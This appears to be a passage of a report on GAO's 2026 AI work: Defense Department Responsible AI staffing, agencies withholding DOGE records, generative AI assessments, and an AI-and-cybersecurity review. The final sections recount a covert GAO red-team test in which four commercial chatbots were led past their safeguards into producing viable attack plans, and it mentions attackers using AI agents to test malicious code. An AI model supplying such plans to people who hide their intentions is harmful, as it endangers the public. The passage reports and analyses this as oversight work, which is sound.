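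Officials doubted that they would fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had made the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-in-command.

The department also has a council where its parts are supposed to work out problems with Responsible AI together. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

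GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so. But EconoTimes reported that four of the ten said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. An Air Force respondent complained that contractors' proprietary models came with too little information about their data or algorithms.

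GAO acknowledged that ten cases cannot represent all 378, and the respondents were describing their own programmes. Still, the three "don't know" answers about monitoring are hard to dismiss, since people who run a system ought to know the answer. The responses also relate more directly to actual systems than the number of vacant posts does, since a small central office could in principle oversee AI well if the services did their part.

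The Defense Department's priorities changed during GAO's audit. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that called for an "AI first" force and models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". GAO argued that troops would adopt AI faster if they could trust it. The department used the same argument for Responsible AI in its 2022 plan.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the Responsible AI office's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which were still open in May 2026.

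The earlier recommendations concern collaboration and staffing. The department had agreed with all seven recommendations in GAO's 2022 audit of its AI strategy and collaboration, so its agreement in 2026 is weak evidence that it will act. GAO (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, which makes it hard to judge how many more people the department needs.

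GAO closed a 2022 recommendation that future AI strategies be more comprehensive, citing the strategy the department issued in November 2023. That decision does not establish whether the January 2026 strategy meets the same standard.

### What the audits can establish

None of the four audits from 2026 was designed to test whether an AI system gives correct answers. The IRS, for example, uses AI to help choose which taxpayers to audit. The agency could carry out all eight of GAO's recommendations and still have a model that selects the wrong taxpayers.

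GAO has good reason to check management first. An agency cannot test a tool it doesn't know it has, and it needs skilled staff to fix a tool that fails. Management problems are also easier to prove, because records show whether a plan is missing or a post is empty. But members of Congress could easily take a clean management audit as proof that the AI system works.

Since April 2025, OMB has required agencies to assess the impact of any "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. This category includes systems that could affect people's privacy or access to certain benefits. If GAO examined a sample of those assessments and repeated some of the tests behind them, it would learn more about whether the systems work than it can from an inventory.

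The audits are also slow, given how quickly AI changes. GAO worked on the Defense audit from September 2024 to October 2026, and on the SBA audit for about 20 months. When the Defense audit came out, the survey answers were more than a year old, although GAO had updated its summaries of the ten cases through March 2026.

### Withheld records

In 2026, agencies withheld records that GAO needed for its reviews of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by order in January 2025. In that order, Trump directed agency heads to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records and computer systems. Agencies also set up their own DOGE teams.

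GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, covers 18 months of work at six agencies. Four reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information. These four agencies did not give GAO enough records to determine how much access the teams had. The other two, the Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs, did not answer GAO's questions about access.

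Agencies gave several reasons for withholding records from GAO's audit of DOGE's data practices, according to Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior minority-party member. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority, and NOAA was apparently one of them.

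GAO replied that it had a legal right to the records and that these and other agencies had routinely given it similar ones for past cybersecurity audits. *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that agencies had also refused to give GAO information for a review of DOGE's staff that August, and that GAO could not verify that all DOGE employees had completed the steps meant to prevent conflicts of interest.

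Two GAO reports from April 2026 suggest what the missing records might have shown. At the Treasury bureau that handles federal payments, GAO found that the DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems, that the bureau had not fully applied its security controls, and that a team member had failed to secure information properly as a result. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered any of the systems they had asked to access. The records that other agencies withheld in September could therefore have cleared those agencies as well as exposed problems.

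Agencies have been more open with GAO about AI than they were in these reviews of data security. The SBA answered questions when GAO audited its AI inventory, and Veterans Affairs took part in the audit of AI purchasing. But officials at OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) declined to meet with GAO for a September 2025 report on the government's AI requirements, though OSTP sent written comments.

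NOAA's legal argument could also affect audits of AI. For example, GAO did the SBA audit for two members of Congress who were both ranking members when GAO published it. The Comptroller General could still start such audits without a request, so the argument would matter most under a Comptroller General who did not want to do so.

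## Assessments of generative AI and the 2026 test of commercial chatbots

GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, though some agencies now dispute how far that right extends. It generally has no right to the records of private companies, which develop most generative AI, so its assessments of the technology have relied on published research, expert opinion and information that developers chose to share. In spring 2026, GAO instead tested four companies' products without the companies' knowledge.

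### How a technology assessment works

In an audit, GAO compares what an agency did with what a law, policy or standard required. A technology assessment usually has no such requirements to check against. GAO's staff start with a few questions, read the research and interview people in government, universities and industry. They may also hold a meeting of experts. The one for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lasted several days.

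Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Research on generative AI goes out of date quickly. Experts know about more recent developments, but their conclusions depend partly on who is invited. A company may be the only source on how it trains and tests its product, but it can leave out what it wants to keep secret.

GAO ends these reports with policy options because the choices often involve competing interests that an auditor has no rule for settling. Making AI companies report their water use, for example, would help local planners but cost the companies money. GAO therefore describes each option's opportunities and possible difficulties, and leaves the decision to legislatures, agencies, standards bodies and industry. None of them has to respond, so the influence of these reports is hard to trace.

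### The two reports from 2024

In its first report on generative AI, issued in June 2024, GAO examined how the technology differs from other AI and what businesses use it for. Drawing on published research and information from developers, GAO explained that generative models are larger and need far more training data than earlier systems. The report was an introduction for members of Congress, and its examples are now mainly of historical interest.

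In October 2024, GAO asked how companies train generative AI models and prepare them for release. It interviewed developers and read their technical documents. The companies commonly used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and had teams from several disciplines evaluate a model before release. They also did "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model produce unwanted output.

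GAO noted that the lack of common evaluation standards made benchmark scores hard to interpret. It also warned that test questions can leak into a model's training data, in which case the model may score well because it has already seen the answers. Several benchmarks on GAO's list, such as GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, have since become too easy to reveal differences between the leading models.

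Developers acknowledged that their models made mistakes and that users could get around the safeguards. They described their training data only in general terms. GAO reported on the companies' safety tests and did not run its own, so it could establish what developers commonly did but not how well those practices worked. Neither of the 2024 reports offered policy options.

### Environmental and human effects

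The April 2025 assessment examined the effects of generative AI on the environment and on people, and what policymakers could do about them. Gary Peters and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had requested it nearly two years earlier, according to Senator Markey's office (2025).

GAO found that generative AI uses significant amounts of energy and water, but that companies generally do not report the details. Most published estimates covered the electricity needed to train a model and the resulting carbon emissions. Few covered water use.

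A model uses electricity not only in training but also every time it answers a request. To estimate its annual consumption, a researcher needs to know how much energy an average request takes and how many requests there are. A chatbot that handles a billion requests a day would use about 110 gigawatt-hours a year at 0.3 watt-hours per request, and ten times as much at 3 watt-hours. Without figures from the company, an outsider may not know which estimate is closer.

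GAO had better figures for data centres as a whole. It cited an International Energy Agency estimate that they used about 4% of US electricity in 2022 and could use 6% in 2026. But it could not determine how much of that was for generative AI, since data centres also do many other jobs, such as storing files and running websites.

The human effects were even harder to measure. GAO focused on five risks. *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists them as unsafe systems, lack of data privacy, cybersecurity concerns, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. GAO avoided firm conclusions about these risks because the technology was changing quickly and developers kept some important technical information private.

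GAO suggested that policymakers could address the environmental effects by improving data collection and reporting, or by encouraging developers to create models that use fewer resources. They could address the human effects by encouraging the use of existing frameworks for managing AI, or by sharing good practices and setting standards. They could also leave current policy unchanged.

The option on data collection seems the most important of these, because without better figures nobody can tell whether more efficient models are reducing total consumption or just making it cheaper to handle more requests. Encouraging companies to report may not be enough, though, because a company that reveals how much energy its model uses may also show competitors something about its costs. Congress could make reporting compulsory for the company and its competitors alike.

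GAO examined agencies' own use of generative AI in July 2025. In May 2026 it published a four-step method for assessing US competitiveness in AI. Claims about which country is ahead in AI depend heavily on the measure used. A country could have the best models but adopt them slowly, for example, or have excellent researchers but too little electricity.

### AI and cybersecurity

GAO's cybersecurity assessment, published on 20 November 2026, covers how AI has strengthened attackers, how it helps defenders, what problems defenders have with it and which policies might help. Attackers and defenders use much of the same technology. Besides the expert meeting, GAO used research, agency documents and interviews. It identified policy goals by reviewing executive orders, national strategies, federal laws and its own list of high-risk government programmes.

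GAO found that AI mostly magnifies familiar kinds of attack. It helps attackers write convincing fraudulent messages, make deepfakes, and work faster and on a larger scale. More recently, attackers have begun using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

GAO gave two examples from 2026. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords. The attacker reportedly got into several of the devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. In June, investigators uncovered a more sophisticated operation, in which AI agents looked for new techniques in security research and tested malicious code against security products.

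Both examples come from industry reporting. Security companies often see attacks firsthand, but many also sell protection against them. The two cases are good evidence that AI can help both beginners and more capable attackers, but they don't show how much additional damage AI causes, since some of these people would have attacked anyway.

Defenders have used some forms of AI for decades, for example to analyse network traffic. Generative AI can also help them find weaknesses in software code and search large amounts of network information quickly. But there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good a generative model is at attack or defence, and the AI tools are a new target for attackers. Experts also told GAO about high costs, a shortage of people with AI skills, fragmented regulation and too little data sharing.

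GAO offered 16 options under four goals:

| Goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Improve guidance and practices | Harmonise security requirements; share more information about threats; close gaps in protection against AI-related privacy risks; apply basic security practices better |
| Fill gaps in research | Study how to adopt AI safely; improve how systems identify AI agents; expand places to test AI |
| Govern AI tools throughout their use | Keep a predictable fallback for critical functions; require human approval for consequential actions; buy AI according to its risks; validate its output before and during use; evaluate whether tools add value; give a senior official responsibility for privacy risks; restrict autonomous, unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it is certified |
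| Strengthen the workforce | Maintain current cybersecurity skills; build expertise in AI |

GAO presents these as options to choose from, and some would be hard to combine. Requiring human approval could stop an AI tool from shutting down a hospital's network by mistake, but it could also delay the response to a fast, automated attack. An agency might sensibly let AI block a suspicious email on its own but require a person to approve disconnecting a whole system.

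Policymakers could restrict AI in important functions until someone certifies it, but GAO found no accepted criteria for evaluating these models, so better testing would probably have to come first. Basic security, by contrast, needs no new research. The devices in the February attack had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. This old precaution would probably have kept the attacker from using many of the stolen passwords, with or without AI.

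### The covert test

On 18 November, two days before the cybersecurity assessment, GAO released the results of its test of commercial chatbots. Maggie Hassan had asked for the work as the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee because she wanted to know how people could use commercially available AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm.

GAO has long tested government programmes covertly, for instance by applying for subsidised health insurance under false identities. Its test of private AI products was more unusual. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the test, described it in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) as something of a departure from reviewing the government.

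According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, investigators chose the four most-used generative AI platforms as of April 2026: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Grok, from SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI. GAO selected two harmful scenarios with advice from experts and randomly assigned two platforms to each. Brinsa (2026) reported in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that investigators would stop testing a platform once it had produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without it.

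Each of the four platforms produced usable harmful information in less than 12 hours, despite its safeguards. The safeguards activated in every test, through refusals, deleted content or account suspensions. One company suspended GAO's account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

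To judge the results, GAO had outside experts help it decide what it could check safely, and its investigators then interviewed specialists and did their own research and surveillance. GAO considered information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan made with it. It did not verify every step, partly for safety reasons, and it found some errors. These checks still provide better evidence than a transcript alone, since a chatbot's answer can be useless even if it sounds convincing.

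GAO withheld its prompts and the most sensitive details. It also labelled the platforms A to D without revealing which was which. That avoids directing malicious users to a particular product, but it prevents customers and members of Congress from holding any one company responsible for a particular failure.

GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but was concerned that AI could assemble it into a workable plan in hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but GAO could not measure the time saved from four chatbot tests alone. It would also have needed people with similar skills to attempt the same tasks without AI.

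### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Google pointed out GAO had tested earlier models, and that SpaceXAI said it was working to make each new model safer. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains". These replies may all be accurate, but only another test could show whether GAO's investigators would fail today.

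Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can sometimes obtain harmful content and said it took the finding seriously, but it said it could not verify GAO's results. It told GAO that it assumes "any single protection can be defeated" and so uses several layers. For example, a later layer might detect a suspicious account even if the model has answered. But suspending an account after the user has the information may only prevent later misuse. Anthropic also objected to GAO's comparison of the models.

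Walsh told FedScoop that one company had discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. Its representatives said that about a third had received benign answers, a third had been refused and a third redirected towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO had still got the information it wanted.

OpenAI may be the company Walsh meant, because it gave a similar number in its letter to GAO. Brinsa reported that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policies, a failure rate of about 0.9%. If each response independently had a 0.9% chance of failing, a user who received 325 responses would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one failure.

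Real responses are not independent, because a user can adapt each prompt to the previous answer. Answers that seem harmless separately may also become harmful when combined. The share of acceptable responses is therefore a poor measure of whether a persistent user can get what they want. A better test would count how many whole conversations ended in failure.

### What four tests can prove

GAO tried one scenario on each platform. Bypassing a platform's safeguards once proves that they could fail but gives very little information about how often they do. Even a platform that failed in only one of every 20 such attempts could have failed in the one GAO made.

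Four failures in four attempts are stronger evidence of a general problem. If all four platforms had the same failure rate, and it was below about 47%, the chance of all four failing would be less than 5%. But there is no good reason to assume that the platforms were equally safe. The calculation would also apply only to investigators as capable and persistent as GAO's, using those scenarios and the models available that spring, so it does not give the chance that an ordinary malicious user would succeed.

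The results also do not support a ranking of the products. GAO tested two platforms on one scenario and two on the other, so a difference between the pairs could reflect the scenario. Even platforms given the same scenario cannot be ranked, because each was tested only once. To compare them fairly, GAO would need to run many conversations on every platform, with the same scenarios, the same time limits and testers of similar skill.

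Some of Walsh's comments went further than this evidence. He told FedScoop that working out the motive behind a question was "currently beyond this technology", which four successful attempts can't establish. The attempts support the narrower conclusion that the safeguards on four leading products did not reliably stop determined people who hid their intentions.

Hassan responded that the threat to public safety was "no longer theoretical" and that a major attack planned with AI would eventually happen unless Congress acted. GAO was more careful, noting that the time needed to get results could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It made no recommendations in the report.

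Mascaro reported that Hassan plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks after she takes over the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in January. The committee could ask the companies for their own test results, including how often persistent users get past the safeguards, and could subpoena them if the companies refused.
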